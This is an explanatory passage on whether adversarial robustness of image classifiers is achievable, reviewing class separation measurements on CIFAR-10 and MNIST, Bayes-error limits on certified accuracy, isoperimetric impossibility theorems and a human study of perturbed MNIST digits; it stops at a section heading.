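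Training failed earliest on CIFAR-10, the dataset with the most room between classes, so crowding is a poor explanation for the failure. At a budget of 1.5, two images from different classes conflict only if they are at most 3.0 apart. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) reports that the average cat is an l2 distance of 9.93 from its nearest neighbour in any other class, and the average horse 10.05. Bhagoji and colleagues also observe that reducing the best possible accuracy to chance takes a much larger l2 budget on CIFAR-10 than on the other two datasets.

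### Three or more classes

With three classes, knowing which pairs of images conflict doesn't determine whether an attacker can reach a single point from three images, one from each class. If a cat, a dog and a horse all conflict with one another, there may be such a point, or there may be only separate meeting points for each pair.

Dai and colleagues handle both cases with a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. They allow the classifier to answer at random, with chosen probabilities. Let qᵥ be the probability that it classifies image v correctly under the worst attack, and let pᵥ be the weight of that image in the dataset. The program is:

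- maximise Σ pᵥqᵥ, the robust accuracy
- with every qᵥ at least 0
- and with Σ qᵥ at most 1 over every group of images, all of different classes, whose balls share a point.

The last condition holds because the attacker can move every image in the group to the shared point, where the classifier's probabilities for all classes sum to 1. The lowest robust error is 1 minus the maximum. Dai and colleagues record these groups in a conflict hypergraph, which extends the conflict graph by letting one link join more than two images.

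For three equally weighted images with a common meeting point, the three probabilities sum to at most 1, so the lowest error is 2/3. If the images meet only in pairs, the classifier can set each probability to 1/2 by splitting its answer evenly between the two possible classes at each meeting point, so the lowest error is 1/2. In either case, a classifier that always gives a definite answer can get only one of the three right.

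In l2, the ε-balls around a set of images can overlap in pairs without all sharing a common point. For example, if three images are each 1.8ε from the others, the smallest ball containing all three has a radius of about 1.04ε, so no point is within ε of all of them. This cannot happen in l∞, where the balls are cubes with parallel sides, because such cubes always have a common point if every two of them overlap.

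The full program is too large to solve for ten classes, since it would need every group of up to ten images. Dai and colleagues computed a lower bound on the error using only the small groups, and an upper bound using a separate method. For CIFAR-10 at an l2 budget of 4, the lower-bound calculation took about three minutes with pairs alone and nearly three hours with groups of three included. With groups of four, it had not finished after a day. The larger groups barely affect the lower bound at small budgets. At a budget of 3, CIFAR-10 has about 3 million groups of three and 10 million groups of four, but including them did not change the lower bound, which was already nearly equal to the upper bound.

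For three MNIST classes (the digits 1, 4 and 7), they solved the full program. The lowest robust errors were:

| l2 budget | Full training set | 1,000 training images per class | 1,000 test images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.45% | 0.20% | 0.25% |
| 2.5 | 2.60% | 1.93% | 1.49% |
| 3.0 | 10.98% | 8.77% | 7.73% |
| 3.5 | 25.87% | 22.83% | 21.81% |
| 4.0 | – | 40.83% | 39.87% |

The minimum error rises above zero at a budget somewhere below 2.0 and then increases steeply. It is higher on the full training set than on the smaller samples at every budget, because adding images adds close neighbours. A bound computed from a sample therefore probably understates the unavoidable error for the whole distribution.

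For all ten classes of CIFAR-10, Dai and colleagues give an optimum of 0 at l2 budgets of 1 and 2. The 0 at a budget of 2 is probably rounded, because the closest pair that Risse and colleagues found among 10,000 CIFAR-10 images is 3.61 apart, so it comes into conflict at a budget of about 1.8. One or two conflicts among tens of thousands of images hardly affect the error. The usual l2 budget of 0.5 is well below the point where the optimum rises above zero on either dataset.

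At larger budgets, the conflicts come mainly from a few pairs of classes. On MNIST at a budget of 3, the digit pairs 4/9 and 7/9 have much higher unavoidable errors than other pairs. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4, the worst pair is birds and deer, and frogs conflict with both.

### Training errors far above the optimum

Dai and colleagues also trained a wide residual network on three CIFAR-10 classes (planes, birds and ships), with 1,000 images of each. They used TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises changes in the network's output around each image, and then attacked the same images the network had trained on. At an l2 budget where the optimal robust error is near zero, the network's robust error stayed at about 0.6. A classifier that gives every image the same label would have an error of 0.67.

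The network could not fit even its own training set, so this failure is not a problem of generalizing to new images. Larger networks helped slightly at a budget of 1 and generally not at all at higher budgets. Dai and colleagues also tried removing the images that even the best classifier must get wrong, in case these were disrupting training. At a budget of 3, this raised the error over the full training set from 0.57 to 0.64.

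The networks that Yang and colleagues trained on test images did fit their data almost perfectly, but at an l∞ budget of 0.031. The two results are compatible because standard networks can fit robust boundaries at the usual l∞ budget, while current training fails at larger l2 budgets that are still far below the point where conflicts between images make errors unavoidable.

### A distribution where accuracy and robustness do conflict

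The best-known argument that robustness must cost accuracy comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They construct an artificial problem with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and two kinds of feature:

- one strong feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise
- d weak features, each drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

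Each weak feature alone barely helps predict the class, but their average predicts it well. If d is 10,000 and η is 0.03, the average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is correct more than 99% of the time. The strong feature alone is correct 95% of the time if p is 0.95.

An attacker with an l∞ budget of 2η, here 0.06, can shift every weak feature from a mean of η to −η. The weak features then look exactly like those of the opposite class, and a classifier that relies on them is nearly always wrong. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p) against this attack. With p = 0.95, a clean accuracy of 99% limits robust accuracy to 19%, and one of 96% limits it to 76%.

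Some inputs have a strong feature of +1 but weak features that look like class −1. Without an attack, these are nearly always members of class −1 whose strong feature has flipped, so an accurate classifier must usually label them −1. But the attacker can make most members of class +1 look exactly like these inputs, so a classifier that labels the rare natural cases correctly will mislabel the common attacked ones.

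The proof is correct, but the data are not separated. Gaussian distributions are unbounded, so any combination of weak features can occur in either class, and the strong feature sometimes has the wrong value. The existence theorem therefore does not apply for any positive r. Yang and colleagues add that the result requires a budget of at least 2η, the full distance between the class averages of each weak feature. On CIFAR-10, the usual l∞ budget is less than a sixth of the distance between the closest pair of images from different classes.

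Tsipras and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They accept that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier may exist for a particular benchmark, but argue that existing networks may owe some of their accuracy to weak, easily altered features. Robust training would stop networks from using those features, and accuracy would fall. Class separation doesn't refute this explanation of what networks learn, because the existence theorem only shows that such a classifier is possible.

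### Theorems that start from a classifier's errors

Other researchers have proved that adversarial examples are inevitable for broad families of data. Their proofs mostly use isoperimetric inequalities, which give a lower bound on how much a set grows when one adds every point within ε of it. In these proofs, the set is usually the points that a classifier gets wrong.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains that, for a standard Gaussian distribution, the set that grows least is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat cut. If the errors have a probability of 1% and form a half-space, the cut is 2.33 from the centre. Half of all points then lie within 2.33 of an error, and 99% lie within 4.65. Errors of any other shape are at least as easy to reach. These distances are the same in any number of dimensions, but the typical point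 moves further from the centre as dimensions are added. In 3,072 dimensions, the typical point is about 55 from the centre, so an attacker can reach an error from nearly every point by moving it less than a tenth of that distance.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, study this effect on separated data. Their two classes are the surfaces of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. They prove that if a classifier gets any fixed share of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of dimensions. At a 1% error rate in 500 dimensions, that average is at most about 0.10.

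"Adversarial Spheres" describes a network trained on 50 million points to tell two concentric spheres apart. It made no errors on 20 million random test points. A deliberate search still found errors on the spheres, at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. A test set can therefore miss errors that an attacker finds easily.

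But the theorem applies only to classifiers that make some errors, and a classifier for this dataset need not make any. A sphere of radius 1.15 separates the classes perfectly and is 0.15 from every point of both. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network, whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere). With unlimited training data, it classified every point on both spheres correctly, so it had no adversarial examples on them. With a million training points, 325 of its 500 boundary coefficients were outside the range needed for perfect accuracy, although its estimated error rate was only about 10⁻²⁰.

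Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, extends this kind of result to many more distributions. The theorem assumes that each class satisfies a transport inequality, a condition that makes its points concentrate in the way that Gaussian points do, with a noise level σ. It also assumes that the classifier makes some errors on the class. Attacks then start to succeed on most points at a distance of about

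σ √( 2 log(1/error rate) ).

At an error rate of 1%, this distance is about 3σ. The distance grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero, so the theorem doesn't rule out a perfect classifier. The transport inequality is also a strong assumption for photographs. It fails for any class that consists of isolated clusters, and therefore for any finite dataset.

Dohmatob also gives an l∞ version, in which the critical distance is smaller by a factor of √d. This reduction cannot hold for every classifier. For example, if a class is a standard Gaussian and the classifier errs only where the first coordinate exceeds 2.33, the attacker must change that coordinate by the same amount in l∞ as in l2, however many other coordinates there are.

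Bhagoji and colleagues point out that such theorems derive a classifier's robustness from the errors it already makes on clean data, whereas their own bounds use optimal transport to give the error of the best possible classifier, even when that classifier makes no clean errors.

### Theorems that start from the spread of the data

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that a smooth generator produces each image from a random Gaussian vector, called the latent vector, and makes no assumption about errors. If the generator never changes the image by more than L times the change in the latent vector, and no class covers more than half of the distribution, then at least 80% of images are within 2L of an image that the classifier labels differently. This distance is small compared with the size of a typical image when the latent vector has many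 dimensions.

The key assumption is that the generator is smooth across classes. If such a generator turns one latent vector into a cat and another into a dog, moving gradually between the vectors changes the picture gradually, and every picture in between counts as a possible image. The label must change somewhere along this path, so the classes cannot be separated. If the classes are at least 2r apart, the generator's output must jump by at least 2r where the class changes. The general theorem of Fawzi and colleagues allows such jumps, but it then doesn't guarantee adversarial examples closer than the size of the jump.

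They note that if human vision is robust to small changes, then smooth generators with many latent dimensions cannot accurately model natural images. Their paper also contains a result similar to the existence theorem. They take a classifier that resists changes of size R between possible images, and extend it by giving every other point the label of the closest possible image. The extended classifier resists arbitrary changes of size R/2. For classes 2r apart, this gives a radius of r, the same as Yang and colleagues found.

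Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, assume instead that each class is spread widely through the cube of possible images. Let U be the greatest density of a class, relative to images made of uniform random noise, for which U is 1. If a classifier assigns at most half of the cube to that class, then a random image of the class is either misclassified or within an l2 distance ε of an error, with a probability of at least

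1 − U × exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

For pure noise and an l2 budget of 1, this probability is above 99.9%, but photographs are very different from noise. At the usual l2 budget of 0.5, the formula gives a positive number only if U is below about 15, which requires the class to fill at least about a fifteenth of the cube. A class of recognisable photographs must fill far less, because even a slight limit on pixel values excludes almost all of the volume in high dimensions. For example, the images in which every channel stays below 0.99 fill only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the CIFAR-10 cube.

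The formula is even weaker in l∞. At 8/255 its value is negative even for pure noise, so it guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and show that some sets really do grow that slowly in l∞, so it is not just a flaw in their method. They also derive a tighter formula, but for a class filling a tenth of the cube it still requires U below about 12.

They do not claim that adversarial examples are inevitable for real images, a question they call ill-posed because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's budget and the norm, and nobody knows the exact distribution of real photographs. They also show that high dimension alone does not cause adversarial examples. Enlarging MNIST images by repeating each pixel adds dimensions, but the l2 change needed to fool the best possible classifier grows in proportion to the width of the image, so resisting attacks is no harder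 than before.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) later used isoperimetry to prove that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples. The result covers only untrained networks, so it does not limit how robust the best classifier for a separated dataset can be.

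## Checking whether separated samples mean separated classes

The existence theorem covers only the measured images, but a useful classifier has to work on new ones. Yang and colleagues ran a control showing that the measurement alone provides little information about new images.

### The same test with random labels

Yang and colleagues gave every image a random label and searched again for the closest pairs with different labels. All distances below are l∞ distances between training images.

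| Dataset | Required (2ε) | Minimum, random labels | Minimum, true labels | Average, random labels | Average, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.200 | 0.231 | 0.737 | 0.902 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.063 | 0.125 | 0.212 | 0.476 | 0.479 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.012 | 0.094 | 0.259 | 0.264 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.180 | 0.485 | 0.492 |

When labels are assigned at random, CIFAR-10 passes the separation test with twice the required distance, and MNIST passes at a budget of 0.1. SVHN fails. Restricted ImageNet also fails, because it contains duplicate images and some of the copies get different labels.

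The existence theorem therefore gives a classifier that is perfectly robust on the stored, randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images. No classifier can have an expected accuracy above 10% on new images with new random labels. Passing the test rules out conflicts among the stored images, but it isn't evidence of accuracy or robustness on new ones.

### What the true labels add

The minimum is still larger under the true labels, which is somewhat informative. Random labelling gives different labels to about 90% of pairs, including pairs that show the same kind of object, so its minimum is close to the smallest distance between any two images. Under the true labels, any two CIFAR-10 training images closer than 0.212 belong to the same class. At least one such pair exists, since the minimum under random labelling was 0.125.

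If labels had nothing to do with images, each of these close pairs would have only a 10% chance of sharing a label, and ten separate pairs would all match about once in ten billion tries. The evidence is stronger if more pairs lie below 0.212, but we can't tell how many do from the two minima, and some are probably near-copies of one photograph. Still, the matches suggest that labels are consistent over very short distances.

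The averages describe the typical image better. Both searches compare each CIFAR-10 image with about 45,000 others. The true-label search uses the nine other classes, and the random-label search uses a random 90% of the dataset. If images of the same class were closer together than images of different classes, the random-label search would usually find a nearer neighbour. But the average distance falls by only 0.003 with random labels, less than one brightness level out of 255. On MNIST it falls from 0.990 to 0.902, so class makes a visible difference there.

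### Why small samples look separated

In high dimensions, a sample can look separated even if its classes overlap completely. Suppose the images in two classes are all uniform random noise with d channels. Nobody can tell the classes apart, so the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier can reach, is 50%.

Draw 25,000 images from each class, which makes 625 million pairs with different labels. Two independent random values between 0 and 1 differ by at most t with probability 2t − t². For t = 16/255, the distance that a budget of 8/255 requires, this is about 0.12. A pair conflicts only if all d channels are that close, so the expected number of conflicts shrinks very quickly:

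| Channels | Expected conflicting pairs |
|---|---|
| 5 | about 17,000 |
| 10 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 0.0000000003 |

With 20 channels, the sample almost always passes the test, and CIFAR-10 has 3,072. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are similar, so photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than noise does, but still in well over 20.

Bhagoji et al. and Dai et al. computed lower bounds on error from conflicts between sampled images, and these bounds have the same weakness. For the 20-channel noise, the bounds would be zero, although the unavoidable error is 50%.

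Yang and colleagues found no close pairs between the test and training images, so they expect such pairs to be rare. Finding none among 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images implies, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.03% of new images lie within 2ε of a training image from another class. This limit covers only those 50,000 training images, so a new image could still be that close to an image from another class that nobody has collected. The test would also find no close pairs in the 20-channel noise.

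### How the minimum falls as the sample grows

The smallest l∞ distance between CIFAR-10 classes fell from 0.27 among 10,000 images to 0.212 in the full training set. The smallest l2 distance also fell, from 3.61 in Risse and colleagues' measurements to 2.83 on the full training set in *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024). On MNIST, the smallest l2 distance fell from 3.03 to 2.40.

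If the classes have a real gap between them, this fall must stop when the minimum reaches the width of the gap. Otherwise it continues towards zero. A rough extrapolation shows how much data it would take to tell. Suppose the minimum shrinks in proportion to a power of the number of images, N. The two CIFAR-10 figures in l∞ then give

minimum ≈ 0.212 × (50,000 / N)^0.15.

At that rate, the minimum would reach 0.063 at around 160 million images. This estimate is rough, because rounding in the 0.27 alone could put it anywhere from about 90 million to more than 300 million, and each minimum depends on a single pair. Still, it shows that 50,000 images are far too few to distinguish a real gap from sparse sampling.

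Generated images make it easy to check a larger sample. Park and colleagues trained some of their networks with a million additional CIFAR-10-style images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. If there is no gap between classes, the formula predicts a minimum separation of about 0.135 among a million images. A minimum that stayed near 0.2 would be evidence for a gap, although a generator can also produce images that are mislabelled or halfway between two classes.

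### Nearest neighbours in pixel space

Test images are far from training images of their own class as well as those of other classes. In the random-label control, the average CIFAR-10 test image was 0.475 from its nearest neighbour in a random 90% of the training set, and its nearest neighbour in the whole training set can't usually be much closer. The guarantee covers only a ball of radius 0.106, half the minimum separation, around each training image. The typical test image is more than four times that distance from the nearest training image, so it lies outside every ball.

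The outcome between the balls depends on how the classifier fills in that space. The nearest-neighbour classifier is the simplest option, and Park and colleagues measured its accuracy on test images using several norms. In the table, l1 is the sum of the absolute differences over all channels, and STL-10 is a ten-class set of 96 × 96 photographs.

| Dataset | l∞ | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 78.92% | 96.92% | 96.31% |
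| CIFAR-10 | 18.23% | 35.46% | 39.59% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.53% | 17.56% | 19.83% |
| STL-10 | 11.34% | 28.01% | 31.65% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 21.15% | – | – |

For about 82% of CIFAR-10 test images, the nearest training image in l∞ belongs to the wrong class. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. The same classifier is perfectly robust at 8/255 on the training images, so perfect robustness on a separated sample can go with very poor accuracy on new images. (The paper's main table prints the l∞ error rates under the heading "accuracy", so its figure of 81.77% for CIFAR-10 is the share of mistakes.)

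Park and colleagues explain this with a stricter condition than separation, which they call alignment. A dataset is aligned if the smallest distance between classes is greater than the largest distance within any class. An image's nearest neighbour then always has the right label. None of the datasets they measured is aligned. In l∞, each contains two images of the same class at a distance of 1.0, the greatest possible.

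Alignment is sufficient for good classification but not necessary, so their conclusion that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is inherent in pixel space does not follow. Suppose each image has two channels. Cats lie along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and dogs along the line from (0, 0.2) to (1, 0.2). Each class is 1.0 long and the gap is only 0.2, so the data are not aligned. But a straight boundary at height 0.1 classifies every image correctly and stays 0.1 away from all of them. Nearest neighbour can still do badly if the training set contains only the cat at (0, 0) and the dog at (1, 0.2). It would misclassify a new cat at (0.9, 0), which is 0.9 from the training cat but about 0.2 from the dog.

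In the paper's own measurements of the last feature layer of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the smallest l1 distance between classes was 1.4 and the largest within a class was 23.5, so the features were not aligned either. Nearest neighbour on those features still classified 92.65% of the test images correctly. Its low accuracy on pixels shows that pixel distance is a poor guide to what a picture contains. An accurate and robust classifier has to learn something more useful from the training images, and the separation figures do not show whether it can.

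### A reviewer's objection

A reviewer of Yang and colleagues' paper for NeurIPS 2020, a machine-learning conference, objected that no real-world classes are well separated. The reviewer wrote that benchmarks are curated, while real photographs vary in lighting and lens conditions, and other objects partly hide the subject.

The authors replied that the reviewer had confused separation, which is only a minimum distance, with a stronger idea of well-separated classes. They argued that a change of lighting adds variety within a class but does not make a picture look like one from another class. In their example from Restricted ImageNet, a picture of a turtle still looks like a turtle after it is moved towards a picture of a fish by twice the attack budget. The reviewer raised the paper's score but wrote that the reply had settled only some of the concerns.

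The reply is right about the definition, but its treatment of lighting is too hasty. Darkening two pictures by the same factor shrinks the distance between them by that factor. The closest differently labelled CIFAR-10 training images are 54/255 apart, so at 29% of their original brightness they would be less than 16/255 apart and would conflict at the usual budget. Haze and low contrast have a similar effect. A person could probably still recognise many pictures at that brightness, and outdoor cameras take many pictures that dark. Yang and colleagues themselves warn in the published paper that relying on curated benchmarks may create a false sense of security.

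### A limit calculated from Bayes error

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that classes of real images do overlap, and they calculate how much the overlap limits certified accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and for which a mathematical proof shows that no perturbation within the budget changes its answer. For CIFAR-10, they calculate a maximum of 67.49% at an l∞ budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget. A larger budget would lower the maximum further.

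The calculation goes like this:

1. Estimate how probable each image is under each class. For CIFAR-10, they use kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump of probability on every known image and adds up the bumps.
2. Spread each class's probability evenly over the ball of radius ε around every point, because a robust classifier has to give an image's neighbours the same label. Zhang and Sun prove that this spreading can never reduce the Bayes error.
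3. Give every point its most probable class. Count all the probability within ε of a point with a different class as error.
4. Everywhere else, count the probability of the less probable classes as error.
5. Subtract the total error from 100%.

The method does well on Moons, an artificial dataset with two features and two crescent-shaped classes that overlap because of added noise. The exact probabilities are known, so step 1 needs no estimate. With a budget of 0.15, the limit is 85.72%, and a small network trained for provable robustness reached 84.24%.

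For photographs, the argument depends on step 1. At a budget of 2/255, no two stored CIFAR-10 images come close to conflicting, so nearly all of the 32.51% error must come from the assumptions about the space between images that are built into the bumps.

If we put a Gaussian bump on a single cat at 0.2 and a single dog at 0.6 on a line, the Bayes error depends on the width of the bumps. It is about 0.003% for a standard deviation of 0.05 and about 16% for 0.2, even though the two images are the same. When images have 3,072 channels and most are far from their neighbours, it is hard to choose the width from the data.

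The formula also counts some avoidable errors. Step 2 spreads the classes by ε, and step 3 then requires robustness at ε for the spread-out classes. The error is therefore zero only if the original classes are 3ε apart, although 2ε is enough to avoid every error. For example, suppose cats lie evenly between 0 and 1, dogs lie evenly between 1.25 and 2.25, and the budget is 0.1. No attack within the budget can cross a boundary at 1.125, but the formula gives an unavoidable error of about 0.6%. This overcounting can't explain the CIFAR-10 result, because the stored images are also much more than 3ε apart.

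### Disagreement between human labellers

Zhang and Sun anticipate the objection that real datasets are well separated, and answer that taking and compressing a photograph destroys information, so some pictures could belong to more than one class. One of their examples is a photograph that looks like a cat but could be a dog seen from behind. If a cat and a dog can produce the same small picture, the two classes overlap, but a dataset with one label per picture will never show the overlap.

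The cited evidence is CIFAR-10H, for which about 50 people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. People disagreed about more than a third of the images, but a single dissenting answer out of 50 counts as disagreement. Even if no image were ambiguous and each person clicked the wrong button only 1% of the time, about 39% of the images would have at least one wrong answer.

The amount of disagreement is more informative than the number of images with any disagreement. Zhang and Sun estimate that the Bayes error of CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, before any attack, is between 3.1% and 5.2%. Even at 5.2%, the density estimate and the spreading would account for more than 27 of the 32.51 percentage points.

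The accuracy of ordinary classifiers suggests an even lower Bayes error for CIFAR-10. The Vision Transformer, a large network that Google researchers introduced in 2020, classified 99.5% of the test images correctly. A classifier can't beat the Bayes error except by luck, so the images must contain enough information to predict nearly all of the official labels. Some of the people who labeled images for CIFAR-10H were probably unsure about images that do contain this information.

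The classes therefore seem likely to overlap slightly. This would rule out perfect accuracy, with or without an attack, but it doesn't support a limit as low as 67%.

### Comparing the limit with trained networks

Zhang and Sun point out that the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 rose only from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, which fits a limit of 67.49%. Later certified results are also below that limit. But the limit applies to the best possible classifier, even if no one can prove that classifier is robust. A network's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack, so both are relevant to checking the limit.

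The first three rows below come from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025). STAPS and SABR are training methods designed to make proofs easier, and BRONet-L is a network whose layers limit how fast its output can change. The last row is the most robust CIFAR-10 network in the RobustBench tables.

| Network | l∞ budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack (upper bound) | Certified accuracy (lower bound) |
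|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAPS | 2/255 | 79.8% | 65.9% | 62.7% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 79.5% | 65.8% | 62.6% |
| BRONet-L | 2/255 | 81.6% | 68.8% | none in l∞ |
| Best on RobustBench | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | none |

BRONet-L's 68.8% is slightly above the limit of 67.49%, but this doesn't refute the limit, because a stronger attack might succeed on a few more images. The RobustBench network is much stronger evidence against it. Any image that resists every change of up to 8/255 also resists every change of up to 2/255, so the network's accuracy at 2/255 must be at least as high as at 8/255. For the limit to hold, AutoAttack must have missed a successful perturbation within 2/255 on at least 6% of the test images, despite searching a ball four times as wide. That is very unlikely, so the limit is almost certainly too low.

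Another plausible explanation for the slow progress of certified accuracy is that proof methods work poorly on large networks. Papers in this field usually test a convolutional network with only seven layers, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) and Zhang and Sun do. Researchers are also still finding better training methods. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) trains networks to imitate adversarially trained ones, and reports gains at 2/255 similar to those of the best earlier advances.

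In a follow-up, Zhang and Sun (2024), in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, relax the requirement. They count an image as robust if the network keeps its answer on at least 90% of the ball, and allow it to fail on the rest. The best CIFAR-10 network then scores 90.63% at 2/255, within about 0.2 points of the new limit. This is a much weaker kind of robustness, since an attacker needs only one bad point. Their theorem guarantees that the optimal classifier keeps its answer throughout a smaller ball of radius

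ε × (1 − (2κ)^(1/n)),

where κ is the share of failures allowed and n is the number of channels. With κ = 0.1 and n = 3,072, that radius is about one two-thousandth of ε. Zhang and Sun also acknowledge in this paper that the class probabilities their limits require can be hard to obtain.

### If the classes are mostly apart

A useful classifier doesn't need perfect separation of all possible images. Ambar Pal, Jeremias Sulam and René Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, give a condition that allows some overlap. Suppose each class has a core set of images containing all but a share δ of its probability, and at most a share γ of each class lies within 2ε of another class's core. Then a classifier exists with a robust error of at most δ + γ.

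The classifier gives every point within ε of a class's core that class's label, and labels points within ε of more than one core arbitrarily. If an image is in its own class's core and more than 2ε from every other core, every point within ε of the image gets the right label. The classifier can therefore fail only on images outside their class's core or within 2ε of another core. If each of these groups makes up 1% of each class, the robust error is at most 2%.

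Pal and colleagues also prove a result in the other direction. In high dimensions, a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class concentrates most of its probability in a tiny fraction of the cube. Classes of photographs very probably do, because almost every point in the cube looks like noise. But classes that occupy tiny volumes can still lie right next to each other, as two thin sheets can. The condition also requires γ to be small, and γ can't be measured from 50,000 images. The best indirect evidence that it is small is that people can usually still recognise slightly altered pictures.

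### If the classes meet

*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) calculates how much attacks harm classification when there is no gap between the classes. It considers two classes and an attacker who can move an image by up to r in l2 distance. The density of images is positive everywhere in the cube. The probability that an image belongs to class 1 varies smoothly across the cube, and the best ordinary classifier switches its answer where that probability crosses 50%.

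They compare a classifier's error under attack with the ordinary Bayes error. Let E be the amount by which its ordinary error exceeds the Bayes error. Let B be the share of images from which an attacker can reach a different answer. They prove that

(E + B) / 2 ≤ extra error under attack ≤ E + B.

A classifier can reduce B with a simpler boundary, but this may increase E. Suppose a small island of class 1 lies inside a region of class 0. If the classifier labels the whole region class 0, it gets the images on the island wrong more often than necessary. If it draws a boundary around the island, an attacker can move images across that boundary. Which choice leads to less error depends on the size of the island and on r. In the worst case, a distribution contains many islands for which both choices lead to large errors.

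The size of the unavoidable cost depends on two numbers. β describes how smoothly the class probability changes in its roughest direction, and α describes how rare ambiguous images are. If αβ is less than 1, the worst-case cost is proportional to

r^( β(1 + α) / (β + 1) ).

With β = 1 and α = 1/2, the added error grows as r^0.75, so halving the attack radius r reduces it by only about 40%. If αβ is greater than 1, the added error is proportional to r. More training data can't remove this error, because it remains even when the whole distribution is known.

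Zhang and colleagues also find a conflict between accuracy and robustness in this setting. For some attack sizes, no method can learn both ordinary classification and classification under attack at the best possible rates. In their one-dimensional example, the extra error under attack is larger by a factor of roughly n^(1/24) for n training examples. Ignoring constants, that is about 1.6 for 50,000 examples.

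This result doesn't contradict the existence theorem, because it assumes a density that is positive everywhere, which rules out a gap between classes. The real distribution of photographs is nothing like that, since it leaves nearly all of the cube empty. The formula gives a rate rather than a percentage, and the paper's experiments use at most three features, so the result can't be used to calculate how much robust accuracy CIFAR-10 classifiers must lose.

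## Checking whether a perturbation within the budget can change what an image shows

The separation test compares images in the dataset with each other. An attacker's image is usually not in the dataset, so the test can't show whether people would still see the original class in it.

### A 1 that people may read as a 7

An idealised MNIST 1 is a vertical stroke of brightness 1 on a background of 0. An idealised 7 has the same stroke plus a bar across the top, also of brightness 1. The two images are 1.0 apart in l∞, so they pass the test at a budget of 0.3, which requires a distance of 0.6.

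An attacker with that budget can draw the bar at brightness 0.3 and dim the stroke to 0.7. The result looks like a 7 with a faint top. It is 0.3 from the original 1 and 0.7 from the stored 7, so the existence theorem's classifier labels it a 1. A person may well read it as a 7. With a budget of 0.4, the bar can reach 0.4 and the stroke can drop to 0.6, which makes them almost equally bright.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines ε*(x) as the size of the smallest change that makes people put image x in another class. The distance from x to the nearest image of another class is an upper limit on ε*(x), because turning x into that image changes its class. But a safe budget has to be below ε*(x), so showing that a budget is safe requires a lower limit, which comparing stored images cannot provide.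 In the example, the upper limit is 1.0, but ε*(x) may be 0.3.

### Altered MNIST digits

Tramèr and colleagues made such changes to real MNIST digits and showed people the results. Their program chose a target class for each test digit; for a 1, this was always 7 or 4. It rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training digits of the target class to find a close match, then moved every pixel of the test digit towards that match as far as the budget allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the budget.

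Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the raters chose the same new label.

| l∞ budget | Changed by the program | Changed by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The raters were unanimous on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits. So at 0.3, the usual MNIST budget, an attacker can turn at least a fifth of the digits into other digits. The true share is probably higher, since a better program or a more patient editor would find more changes. There are no human results for 0.1, the budget that Yang and colleagues used, but at that budget an added stroke would be only a ninth as bright as the dimmed original stroke.

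Robust networks did badly on the digits that had changed class. A network trained at 0.3 with Mądry and colleagues' method kept the original label on 92% of test digits under a PGD attack of that size, but it never agreed with people on the altered digits that they now read differently. An ordinary network agreed with people on 33% of these digits, so adversarial training made an existing weakness worse. Both agreement rates come from few images, because only 21 of the program's 100 digits met the 70% rule at 0.3.

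The researchers also tested a network mathematically proven to label at least 87% of test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4. At that budget, it agreed with people on 63% of the program's digits and 12% of the handmade ones. One would expect these figures from a network that never changes its answer, because people had changed theirs on 37% and 88% of the digits. The proof is correct, but it covers some pictures that most people would say show a different digit.

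### Two kinds of error

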